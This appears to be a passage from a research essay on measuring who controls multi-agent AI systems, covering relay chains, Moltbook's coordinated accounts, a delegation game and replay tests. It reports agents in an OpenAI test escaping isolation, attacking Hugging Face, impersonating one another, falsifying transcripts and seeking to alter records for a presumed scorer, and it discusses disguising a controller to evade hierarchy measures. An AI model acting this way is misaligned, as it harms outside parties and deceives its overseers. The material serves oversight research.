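Mohamed and colleagues reduced the damage by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature near zero, the Llama model lost some accuracy in the first two rounds through French and then remained stable. A stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or change anything also helped. An operator could easily apply both measures to a relay agent.

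Ao and colleagues report the steepest losses over a few hops. They gave 200 multiple-choice questions to gpt-4.1-mini, which answered 90.7 per cent correctly when working alone. Accuracy was 41.2 per cent in a chain of two agents, 43.5 per cent with three and 22.5 per cent with five, the last no better than guessing among four options. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 89.9 per cent alone to 37 per cent with three agents.

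These agents were not relays in the sense used here. In the three-agent chain, the first agent had explicit instructions to analyse the question but not answer it. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, not the question. If the analysis left out the four answer options, the last agent had little basis for choosing a letter. Adding the third agent made no difference to accuracy, which suggests that most of the damage occurred at the first handoff, as it did with the rigid formats in Zeng's experiment.

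Ao and colleagues replaced the prose with four numbers, one for the probability of each answer. A chain of three agents then scored 75.2 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent for prose on the same 50 questions. They credit the structured message for the gain. But the new format also required the first agent to judge the answers, which it was not allowed to do in the prose version, so part of the gain may have come from letting the agent that saw the question answer it.

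A relay can also lose information because the agent writing the message doesn't yet know what matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on tasks that one agent leaves unfinished and another takes over, and all six lost progress at the handoff. A chain of eight agents got only as far as a single agent had after about four "lives". Most of the loss disappeared when an agent that could read the full record wrote the same handover note. This suggests that a controller should keep the original instructions where later agents can read them, rather than rely on each agent's account.

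### Why ownership does not fade in the same way

In all these experiments, a loss at one step carries over to the next. Company ownership works differently, because a majority owner can completely control a firm without owning all of it. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) calculate ownership and control separately in *The network of global corporate control*.

Suppose an investor owns 51 per cent of firm A, and A owns 51 per cent of firm B. The investor's share of B's profits is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26 per cent. If the chain continues in the same way, the investor's share falls to about 13 per cent of the third firm's profits and 7 per cent of the fourth's. These shares follow the q^d formula with q = 0.51. But the investor can outvote everyone else at A, A can outvote everyone else at B, and so on down the chain, so the investor can decide what all the firms do.

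Majority rule keeps control from shrinking by restoring it at every step. A vote of 51 per cent counts as a full decision, and the next firm acts on that decision in full. The same rule can remove control abruptly. If the investor holds 49 per cent of A and a rival holds 51, the investor still gets a quarter of B's profits but has no say in what B does.

To measure control across a whole network, Vitali and colleagues add the value of the firms that a shareholder controls directly to the value that those firms control in turn. If an investor has a majority of firm A, worth $10 million, and A has a majority of firm B, worth $20 million, the investor controls $30 million. This total resembles an agent's reach in a command graph, except that each firm is weighted by its value. Loops cause trouble here too, because simple addition counts the same value repeatedly when firms own shares in one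 another. Vitali and colleagues developed a correction for this.

They applied this method to 43,060 transnational corporations and the owners and subsidiaries connected to them, a network of about 600,000 firms and shareholders. Only 737 shareholders held 80 per cent of the control over the corporations' total value. A group of 147 corporations, which together owned most of one another's shares, held nearly 40 per cent. Control was far more concentrated than revenue under three rules for converting shares into control.

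La Porta and colleagues traced large companies to their ultimate owners in *Corporate ownership around the world* (1999). They found that, of the factors that might shape ownership, including taxes and corruption, only investor protection was statistically relevant. Vitali and colleagues cite this finding to justify combining countries with different laws.

These figures describe the control that shareholders could exercise. Financial institutions made up three-quarters of the core, and there is some dispute over whether they buy shares to direct companies. Vitali and colleagues conclude only that the top shareholders could exert considerable control. By the definition used here, an investor has effective control of B only if changing the investor's decision changes what B does. If each firm ignored its majority owner one time in ten, control would decline with depth.

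A controller's influence can shrink with each relay agent, as an owner's share of profits does through a chain of companies, or it can pass through intact, as voting control can. Suppose a controller sends a ten-word order to translate the archive into German, and each agent in the chain adds background, tips and deadlines until the worker receives 1,000 words. Only one per cent of the text comes from the controller. But if changing "German" to "French" in the original order still changes the language of every translation, the controller still fully controls that choice. An observer who compared only the wording of the first and last messages would wrongly conclude that the controller had little influence.

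### When a relay becomes a decision-maker

An intermediary agent becomes a decision-maker when its own tendencies determine what the workers do. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured how strongly such tendencies affect a text. They passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models and three tasks: rephrasing the text without changing its meaning, writing a new text inspired by it, and continuing it.

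Perez and colleagues measured each text's length, positivity, reading difficulty and toxicity, and fitted a line for each property:

final value = a + s × initial value

The slope s is the share of an initial difference that remains at the end. Suppose that for length, a is 300 characters and s is 0.25. A text of 200 characters would end up at 350 and one of 1,000 at 550, so a gap of 800 characters would shrink to 200. If the texts continued through more chains, they would approach 400 characters, whatever their original length. Perez and colleagues call this end point an attractor, and it is stronger the closer s is to zero.

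Attractors were weakest when agents rephrased a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. The end point also depended on the model. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. So when the task was looser, the original text influenced the result less, and the choice of intermediary model influenced it more. Reply chains on Moltbook, where content also decays with distance, probably resemble the looser tasks more than rephrasing.

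These slopes describe length and tone, not instructions, so they don't show how often a relay would change an order. They do suggest why Zeng's relays preserved so much. Those agents had to reissue a complete brief, which left them little to decide. An agent told to "use this plan as a starting point" has much more freedom, even with the same model and position in the command graph.

An experimenter can separate the controller's influence from the intermediary's by changing the controller's decision while keeping the same intermediary, and separately by keeping the decision while replacing the intermediary. If only a new decision changes what the workers do, beyond the usual random variation, the intermediary is a relay. If both changes affect the workers, the controller and the intermediary share control. If only a new intermediary makes a difference, the supposed controller has no effective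 control over that decision.

As with apparent peers, whether control survives can differ from one decision to another, and an average can hide the difference. A relay that forwards 99 out of 100 instructions correctly has a q of 0.99. If the missing instruction is a different one each time, the controller has almost complete control. If it is always the order to issue refunds, the relay has a veto over refunds, and E for that decision is 0.

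Safety training could produce such a veto without anyone planning it. In the chains that Perez and colleagues ran, toxicity quickly fell to almost zero and had the strongest attractors of the four properties they measured. If a controller sent abusive messages through these models, the models would probably soften them but change its ordinary instructions much less.

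## What has been observed among real AI agents?

In those experiments, researchers decided in advance which agents would pass messages to which others. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents at OpenAI organised itself, with a coordinator whose assignments other agents divided and passed on. Evidence about apparent peers comes mainly from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where some operators seem to have run many accounts at once.

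### A coordinator that nobody appointed

On 8 July, OpenAI began a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each working on its own task. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but many found a place to leave messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the group worked in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

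The agent that started the main message board wanted help with a task it had found impossible. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder gave the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. The newcomer thought too many agents were duplicating each other's work, so it began handing out assignments and eventually sent hundreds.

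Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from close to 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators became busier.

Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments often delegated parts of them. In many cases, the coordinator made a long-running agent a "recruiter" to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. A recruiter stood between the coordinator and the agents doing the work, but was closer to a manager than a relay because it chose which agents to approach and how hard to push them.

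The incident is therefore good evidence that coordinators and sub-delegation can arise among agents that nobody has arranged in a hierarchy. The agents' training may have contributed, though. One researcher noted that it had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers.

Agents could also restrain one another without being anyone's superior. They posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop an action, and named an "owner" for some shared files. In one team, a file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and put a copy in place. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and said it would hold off writing to the file. Control of the file had shifted without an order from a superior, and a command graph does not show that agents could have vetoed the change but did not.

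News also played a large part in the group's biggest change of direction. On 11 July, one agent reproduced another's discovery about Hugging Face and posted it on the board. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join the attack, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the board for some hours. Several agents coordinated the work and assigned parts of it to others, but the original coordinator was not one of the main organisers. A shared aim and a public message could have been enough to cause the shift, though an observer might infer that one controller had ordered it.

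### Direct assignments and downstream reach

Wijk and colleagues also took a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine (30 per cent) had at some point received an assignment through a chain that began with the coordinator. That percentage is three times the coordinator's share of assignments, but it is a share of agents rather than of messages.

The 13 agents used in the earlier examples show how far apart these shares can be:

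| | Star | Tree with three managers | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments the controller sends itself | 12 of 12 (100%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Other agents downstream of the controller | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |

An agent that delegates to other delegators can reach everyone while sending very few assignments, so ranking agents by how many assignments they send would underrate it.

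Downstream reach can also overstate a coordinator's power. An agent counts as downstream after a single assignment from the coordinator, even if it received 50 others from elsewhere. The agents in between could change the work as they divided it up. Measuring the coordinator's control would require changing its decisions and seeing which agents acted differently, which nobody could do afterward.

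The estimate gives a rough limit on GRC. No gap in the GRC formula can be larger than the highest reach in the graph, so GRC can't exceed that reach. If the coordinator reached 30 per cent of the group and no agent reached more, GRC would be at most 0.3, which would make the group look fairly flat even though one agent had organised several of its largest projects. But another agent may have reached further, particularly once the attack had its own coordinators.

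The 30 per cent figure is itself very uncertain. The standard error for nine out of 30 is

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30) = 0.084

An exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 15 to 49 per cent, or about 180 to 590 agents in a group of 1,200. A sample of 120 with the same percentage would have given an interval of roughly 22 to 39 per cent.

This interval covers only sampling error, not mistakes in tracing assignments. In the web version of their report, Wijk and colleagues also show a tree of assignments given to "30 randomly selected downstream agents". The tree's title suggests that they drew these 30 only from agents below the coordinator, so the tree may not represent the whole group.

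### How complete was the record?

Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the source of each one. They found the exact source action for 93 messages and a likely source for six more. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it.

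OpenAI had chosen an earlier set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, so a command graph built from them would have missed most of the arrows, and the missing arrows would not have been a random sample.

Even with the fuller data, it was hard to tell what the messages meant. There was so much text that AI agents did most of the analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice their errors. Wijk and colleagues warn that these AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The 10 per cent estimate also combines figures from two ways of deciding whether a message was an assignment. The investigators had little time to use the results of a separate search for team structures. They did not produce a command graph of all 1,200 agents, so nobody can calculate the group's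 depth or GRC from the report.

The agents made the record less reliable. At least 96 transcripts contain entries agents had falsified, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests. Agents could also post on the board under each other's names. On 13 July, one did so by accident and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature would not have shown whose assignment the sender was carrying out, though a record of delegation could have.

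Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. By then, all 11 agents that an AI classifier had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped, and activity fell sharply. But many ordinary participants had stopped too, and the attack had not given the agents the information they were seeking. The fall in activity therefore doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators.

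### Apparent peers on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts operating the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. This shows that many agents shared an owner, but not that the owner controlled what they did, because one person can start 88 agents and leave them to make their own decisions.

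Other owners were more closely involved. According to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), humans write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. A human can also use a script to post through an agent's account, so a post may not involve any decision by an AI agent. 10a Labs identified two coordinated spam campaigns that produced about 5,000 posts in one minute at their peak.

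Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments between the forum's launch and 5 February, or 32 per cent of those collected for that period. At least two of the four commented on 877 posts, where the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds and three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Almost all of their comments with usable timestamps came on 5 February. Their share of all comments fell to 0.5 per cent in the following days.

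Li concludes that one human ran all four accounts with a script. There is strong evidence that the accounts were coordinated, mainly because they became active and went quiet together, but the evidence for a single operator is weaker. Li compared the 12-second gaps with those expected if comments arrived at random. Comments from separate bots watching the same list of new posts would not arrive at random either. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that the median time to a post's first comment on Moltbook was only 16 seconds, though the four accounts may have contributed to that figure.

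The text of the comments is evidence against a single operator. Each of the four accounts wrote more varied comments than ordinary accounts did, whereas a simple script would probably repeat itself. Li suggests that either several operators ran the accounts or one operator deliberately varied the text.

If one person operated all four accounts, a command graph that included this person would be a star with four arrows and a GRC of 1. The forum's public data leave out the operator, so an observer using only those data would see four accounts with no commands between them and calculate a GRC of 0. These accounts are therefore probably a case of apparent peers, though unlike the three peers in the earlier example, they had no workers of their own.

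### Counting coordinated accounts

Zhang and colleagues looked for coordination across the whole forum, using data on 27,269 agents over nine days. They found signs of it in 3,734 agents, or 13.7 per cent. The signs included similar names, activity at the same times and duplicate content:

- **Names.** They found 301 groups of agents with similar names. The largest contained 141 numbered variants of one name.
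- **Timing.** They found 160 pairs of agents whose activity overlapped by more than half. They used the Jaccard index, which divides what two sets share by everything that is in either set. If two agents are each active in 30 time slots and share 20 of them, their overlap is 20/40, or 0.5. The closest pair had an overlap of 95.3 per cent.
- **Duplicates.** The largest operation posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. The text was a command for creating units of a cryptocurrency.

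Agents with unrelated owners can also show each of these signs. Their owners may choose similar names, especially if the names include a word such as "GPT". Agents whose owners live in the same time zone may be active at the same hours, and Zhang and colleagues found daily rhythms that followed working hours in North America and Europe. Duplicate text is stronger evidence, but agents with different owners could have copied a command that promised them cryptocurrency.

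The count also depends heavily on the rule used to group agents. Li grouped agents whose names matched after removing numbers and common endings such as "bot" and "ai", and counted any group of three or more. This rule alone placed 6,823 of 22,020 agents, or 31 per cent, in groups. That is more than twice the 13.7 per cent that Zhang and colleagues found by combining several signs. Their figure is therefore better read as the share of accounts worth investigating than as a count of puppets.

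None of these methods requires knowing what the accounts were told to do, so they are useful on a public forum. For the same reason, they can't distinguish accounts that obey one controller from accounts that copy each other or run on the same schedule.

### Who was deciding, a human or an agent?

Li also tried to separate agents that posted on their own from agents that a human was prompting. Moltbook agents normally wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the time between posts:

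CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps) ÷ (mean gap)

Gaps between posts of four, four, five and three hours have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2, while gaps of one, one, one and 13 hours have a CoV well above 1. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3 per cent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced.

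Li checked this method using the forum's shutdown after a security breach. When the forum reopened, owners had to log their agents in again. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation, reasoning that humans who were actively prompting their agents would notice the reopening first.

The check is less convincing than these percentages suggest, because an agent that posted before and after the shutdown has one very long gap in its record. If it posted every four hours, ten gaps of four hours and one of 48 would give a mean of eight hours and a CoV of about 1.6, so the method would class a perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Li excludes gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Agents that joined after the reopening would have no such gap, so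 the shutdown may have produced part of the difference.

Li's account is also inconsistent in places. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Either way, the shutdown included 2 February, yet the four busiest accounts supposedly wrote 101 comments that day. In one passage, Li says agents that posted regularly came back before the human operators, the reverse of the main finding. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

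Even a sound check would reveal little about the four accounts, because Li calculated the CoV from posts and left out comments. The broader conclusion that humans were behind much of the activity is still plausible, since it fits the findings of Wiz and 10a Labs. But the Moltbook studies provide good evidence only of humans running several accounts. They provide no evidence of an AI agent presenting itself as several peers, which is a different kind of controller.

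### Do reply chains carry a controller's influence?

If a human writes the first post in a thread, their influence might spread as agents reply to one another. Li examined 267 threads that contained replies to replies. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, average length fell from 119 words in the first post to 65 in direct replies and 16 in replies to those replies. In threads started by autonomous accounts, the averages at the same three levels were 67, 68 and 38 words.

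Li fitted a curve of the form

y(d) = a × e^(−λd) + c

where d is the number of replies from the original post, λ is the rate of decay and c is the level at which the decay stops. The half-life, or ln 2 ÷ λ, was 0.58 replies for the human-influenced threads and 0.72 for the autonomous ones. Li describes this as a forgetting mechanism in conversations between AI agents.

The word counts don't support such a precise claim. With a half-life of 0.72, more than half of the decay should happen by the first reply, but comments in the autonomous threads did not get shorter until the second. A shorter comment may also keep a post's main idea, as when an agent answers an instruction with "Yes, I'll do it".

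Long chains were also rare. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post. Only 0.09 per cent were two or more steps below one of these direct replies, and none was more than four steps below. Most agents reacted to a post and did not pass anything on, so the decay is weak evidence about relays.

Both studies found that agents rarely returned each other's comments. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.1 per cent of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions, and Li, using a different method, found 1.09 per cent. A comment on someone's post is not an order, but a measure that treats one-way influence as hierarchy could easily classify such a forum as a chain of command.

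### An experiment with several real centres

In the OpenAI incident and on Moltbook, investigators had to work out who directed whom. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) avoided this problem with a game in which agents openly chose whether to delegate. Each of the ten runs had 30 agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model.

An agent could stay independent or become a delegate in a group led by another agent, called the centre. Each group lost a fixed 1 per round, shared equally among its members. A delegate lost another 0.6 per round for giving up control, and the centre could take a further 0.4 per round from any delegate it chose to exploit. Delegation lasted five rounds, after which exploited delegates had to leave.

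These rules make large groups cheap to join but hard to keep honest:

| Group size | Delegate's cost per round | Delegate's cost if exploited | Rise in the centre's cost if one delegate leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.14 | 0.024 |
| 14 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 0.005 |

An independent agent pays 1 per round, so joining an honest group is worthwhile once the group has three members. But as the group grows, the centre loses less when a delegate leaves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that the threat of leaving prevents exploitation only in groups of up to seven, assuming that nobody replaces a delegate who leaves. So 30 agents need at least five centres if all of them are to belong to honest groups.

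In five runs, one agent began as the centre of a group of all 30. In the other five, all agents began independently. Every run had periods with two or more groups of three to seven members, which made up 117 of the 200 five-round epochs. The starting arrangement made only a modest difference, with 55 of 100 such epochs after a centralised start and 62 of 100 after an independent one.

No arrangement lasted, and groups grew to as many as 14 members, exploited them, lost them and formed again. In runs with a centralised start, centres exploited delegates in 52.9 per cent of the rounds that delegates played after the first epoch, compared with 42.2 per cent in the other runs. Centres often replaced the delegates who left, which weakened the threat of departure.

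GRC would have changed a lot during some of these runs. With one centre and 29 delegates, it is 1. If the same agents divide into five groups of six, each centre reaches five of the 29 others, and GRC is 25 × 5 ÷ 29² = 0.149. The low score is correct here because each centre makes its own decisions. But a score from one epoch would be a poor guide to the structure in the next.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that the Luna centres had faced. In 1,988 cases, Sol chose to start exploiting at least one more delegate 41.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna. The models disagreed in about a third of the cases. Some of this may be random, but the difference in the overall rates suggests that replacing a centre's model could change how its delegates fare without changing the command graph.

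The experiment shows that language-model agents can form several real centres when the rules reward it. It had only one level of delegation, with no relays or disguised control, and "giving up control" was a penalty in a game. The delegates had no tasks for a centre to direct, so the results can't show how faithfully agents carry out a centre's decisions.

### Has an agent added relays to change a hierarchy score?

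None of these studies describes an agent that added relays to change a hierarchy score, and the agents had no such score to change. The studies therefore can't establish how agents would behave if an overseer began to use one.

The closest behaviour occurred in the OpenAI incident. Many agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had completed their tasks, and at least 20 per cent showed a clear interest in altering those transcripts. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up such a check. This suggests that some agents will try to distort a measure they believe will affect their result, even if nobody is using it. It doesn't show that they would think to disguise their place in a command graph.

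The coordinator itself delegated because it had several large projects to run and hundreds of agents available, and it reasoned that it shouldn't try to own everything.

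## Which measurements would still find the controller?

A score for control should depend on who makes the decisions, however those decisions travel. A measure would therefore have to meet two requirements. Its value should stay the same when a pure relay joins the graph, and it should stay the same when one controller appears as several nodes. None of the measures described so far meets both in every arrangement of the 12 workers:

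| Measure | Unchanged by relays? | Unchanged by a split into peers? |
|---|---|---|
| Rooted depth | Only if the controller keeps direct links to all the workers | Only if the peers don't instruct one another |
| Relative depth, with loop collapse | No | Yes |
| GRC | No | No |
| Height of dominator tree | Only if every worker has a second path | Only if the peers don't instruct one another |
| Random-walk score | No | No |
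| Control centrality | No | Only if the peers don't instruct one another |

A measure can meet both requirements and still be useless, as a formula that gave every graph the same score would be. The share of arrows outside loops is nearly as bad, because it is 1 for every graph without loops. A useful measure must change when control does, for instance when a manager that makes its own decisions replaces a relay.

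No formula based on the arrows alone can find the controller, because relays and managers look the same on the command graph. An observer needs more information, such as the content of the messages, a list of the agents that do the actual work, or the result of an experiment.

Research on web search has produced similar requirements. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine, ranks a page by the pages that link to it. Altman and Tennenholtz (2005) prove in *Ranking Systems* that it is the only ranking method that satisfies five simple axioms. Their results apply to relays if we reverse the arrows of a command graph, so that each worker points to its boss. If 12 workers point only to a relay, and the relay points only to the controller, removing the relay and pointing the workers straight at the controller doesn't change how the other agents rank. Under their "collapsing" axiom,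 merging two peers that answer to the same boss and share no workers doesn't change how everyone else ranks. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) uses a numerical version, in which the merged node's score is the sum of the two peers' scores.

PageRank does not solve the problem, though. Altman and Tennenholtz assume that every node can reach every other, which is false for a graph that contains only commands. Applying their axioms would also remove a manager as readily as a relay, and an observer would still have to know which peers to merge.

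### Contracting relays

An observer who can read the messages can find the relays and remove them before calculating anything. This is called contraction, which means merging one node into another:

1. Pair each order that an intermediate agent received with the orders it then sent.
2. Calculate how much of what it sent remains unexplained by what it received.
3. If that share is below a limit set in advance, such as 5 per cent, merge the agent into the one whose orders it forwards. Where two arrows now join the same pair of agents, keep one.
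4. Repeat until no such agent is left, then calculate the usual measures.

A suitable formula for step 2 is

u = H(sent | received) ÷ H(sent)

H(sent) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the orders an agent sends, and H(sent | received) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the agent received. Suppose an agent's orders name French, Spanish, German and Dutch equally often, so H(sent) is two bits. If the agent forwards the controller's choice, no uncertainty remains and u is 0. If the controller asks only for "a Romance language" or "a Germanic language" and the agent picks one of the two that fit, one bit remains and u is 0.5. If the controller lets the agent choose any of the four, u is 1.

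Contraction turns all four arrangements of relays back into the star, where depth and GRC are both 1. Missing a relay has a limited effect. If the observer recognises only two of the three relays that divide the workers, GRC is 0.976 and depth is 1.33.

A relay that serves two controllers needs more care. Suppose controller A uses it to instruct workers 1 to 6 and controller B uses it to instruct workers 7 to 12. Merging the relay and both controllers into one node would give a GRC of 1. Deleting the relay and drawing arrows from both controllers to all 12 workers would give 0.852. The correct graph is two separate stars with a GRC of 0.426, and the observer can draw it only by tracing each order from the controller that issued it to the worker that received it.

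This method needs a complete log to handle apparent peers. When a fourth agent sends a plan to three peers and the log includes it, their orders are predictable from the plan, so the method merges the peers into that agent. If the plan is missing from the log, the orders have no visible source and the three stars remain.

Contraction can also erase a real manager. With its randomness turned off, a language model tends to give the same output for the same input, so an observer with a good enough predictor would mistake even an independent manager for a relay. In the tree with a controller, three managers and nine workers, contracting the managers raises GRC from 0.94 to 1 and hides three of the four decision-makers. The observer should therefore contract an agent only when a simple rule, such as "the agent copies the order", predicts its output. The observer can also test whether an agent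 was deciding anything by replacing it while keeping its orders the same.

Rare decisions are harder to catch. After 59 consecutive unaltered orders, an observer can be 95 per cent confident only that the agent alters fewer than one in 20. A reviewer may also forward everything because nothing objectionable has arrived yet. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a study of failures in agent systems, Mengzhuo Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hold a verifier responsible if it should have caught an earlier agent's mistake but let it through. That verifier looks the same as a relay in a message log, so contraction would remove the agent they blame.

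### Counting only workers

A simpler repair leaves the relays in the graph but doesn't count them. An agent's worker-only reach is

W = (workers it can reach) ÷ (all workers)

The controller scores 12/12 in the star, and it keeps that score behind one relay, 100 relays in a row, or three relays that divide the workers.

The controller's ordinary reach was also 1 in these cases, because it could reach the relays too. The two measures differ when a group has more than one controller. Suppose A and B each direct six workers, so each reaches 6/13 of the other agents, or 0.46. If B puts ten relays in a row between itself and its workers, A's ordinary reach falls to 6/23, or 0.26, and B's rises to 16/23, or 0.70. B seems to have become far more powerful, but each still directs half the workers, so their worker-only reach stays at 0.5.

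This measure can show that some agent reaches every worker, but it may not show which agent is the controller. If a single relay sits between the controller and all 12 workers, both the relay and the controller score 12/12. As long as the graph contains only commands, the observer can break the tie by choosing the agent that no other agent instructs. If replies also count as arrows, every worker that answers the controller can reach all the other workers too.

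The measure fails when the controller is split into three peers with no links between them. Each peer reaches 4 of the 12 workers, and nothing in the graph shows that the three scores should be added together.

Researchers must also decide which agents count as workers. Many orchestrators do some of the work themselves, and a relay could count as a worker by performing one trivial task. Counting actions instead of agents would help, because a relay that does one task out of 500 would then hardly affect the result.

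### Changing an order to see who reacts

The most direct fix is to measure effective control by changing "French" to "German" in the controller's order and counting the workers that act differently, excluding any that vary from run to run anyway. To keep everything else the same, the observer can save the group's state just before the controller sends the order, then continue from that state several times with each version. If the relays are faithful, the count is 12 however they are arranged, so the test meets the relay requirement without identifying the relays.

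Rewriting the relay's outgoing messages would affect all 12 workers even if the relay decides nothing, because their orders pass through it. To find out whether the relay decides anything, the observer should keep its input the same and let it act again. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar method called C3, which fixes the history up to one agent's decision, samples alternative messages from that agent, and compares what follows. A pure relay would send the same order each time, so the workers' behavior would not change. A controller that could choose either French or German would sometimes choose differently, but one that always chooses French would look like a relay unless the observer forced a different choice.

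Apparent peers need a different test, because rewriting one peer's orders affects only its own four workers, whether or not the peers share a controller. The observer can instead tell only peer A that file 7 is no longer needed. If workers under B and C also drop the file, either one agent is using all three names or the peers have a channel that the log doesn't show. If they don't drop it, that is weaker evidence against a shared controller, since one agent might keep the information it receives under each name separate. If the peers all read the same plan, the observer can also edit the plan. A change in the behavior of all 12 workers would show that whoever writes the plan has control.

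### What the tests require in practice

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, run a test of this kind on agents that do office work for a simulated online retailer. They restore the exact state before one step of a failed run, replace the agent's action, and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also let it continue five times with the original action, because an agent may succeed on a second try anyway. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so four successes out of five with the new action and one out of five with the original give a score of 60 percentage points.

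Thirteen models were asked to choose the replacement actions for 62 failures. The highest scorer, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any of the models. Each run involved only one working agent, so the results don't measure command, but the placebo would apply directly to a group.

Testing each agent in a group of 14 with five real and five placebo continuations would take 140 runs of the whole group, which is a serious objection to the test. A live test might also send a customer the wrong refund or cause agents to change their plans, which is a good reason to run it on a copy of the group.

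However, a copy may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored each one several times. The restored copies agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in nine cases when tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving it too removed every difference.

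That experiment shows that comparing copies with one another is not enough, so the observer should compare at least one unaltered copy with the live run. It doesn't show how often the problem would spoil a test of control, because no language model took part and the final outcome was the same in every case.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also distinguish changing what an agent sees from changing what has happened. If the observer changes the order to German after worker 5 has translated half of file 7 into French, the worker sees an order that doesn't match its work. Its reaction may be poor evidence of what it would have done if the order had been for German from the start. The observer therefore has to start from a state saved before the order was given.

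Replacing a relay can also disturb the group by changing where orders appear to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion*, in which researchers changed the apparent source of a wrong claim but kept its text identical. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A worker might likewise treat the same order differently depending on whether it comes from a familiar relay or directly from the controller. A replacement relay should therefore keep the old one's name and role, so that only the model behind it changes.

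Testing one message at a time takes less computation than replaying a whole group. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) reruns a message while keeping the task and the earlier conversation fixed, and measures how much the receiver's probability for each possible answer changes. This can reveal influence that a count of actions would miss. For example, an order might raise the probability that a worker chooses German from 10 to 40 per cent, yet the worker may still choose French. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which an outside observer may not have.

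An observer can measure a message's influence without being able to read it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) studies agents that send each other strings of numbers instead of text, and scores a message by how far it shifts the receiver's choices. An observer could hardly find relays by comparing such messages by eye, but could still test how the workers respond to them.

Some agents with the authority to influence others never use it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) compares how often one agent approves another's proposal with and without a prompt telling the proposer to exert influence. It reports the effect of the prompt separately from the effect of an attempt to influence. Suppose the prompt raises approval by 10 percentage points, but only half of the prompted agents try to exert influence and none of the unprompted agents do. If the prompt works only through those attempts,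 an attempt raises approval by 20 points. Similarly, appointing a controller may have much less effect than the orders it chooses to give.

### Measuring dependence without orders

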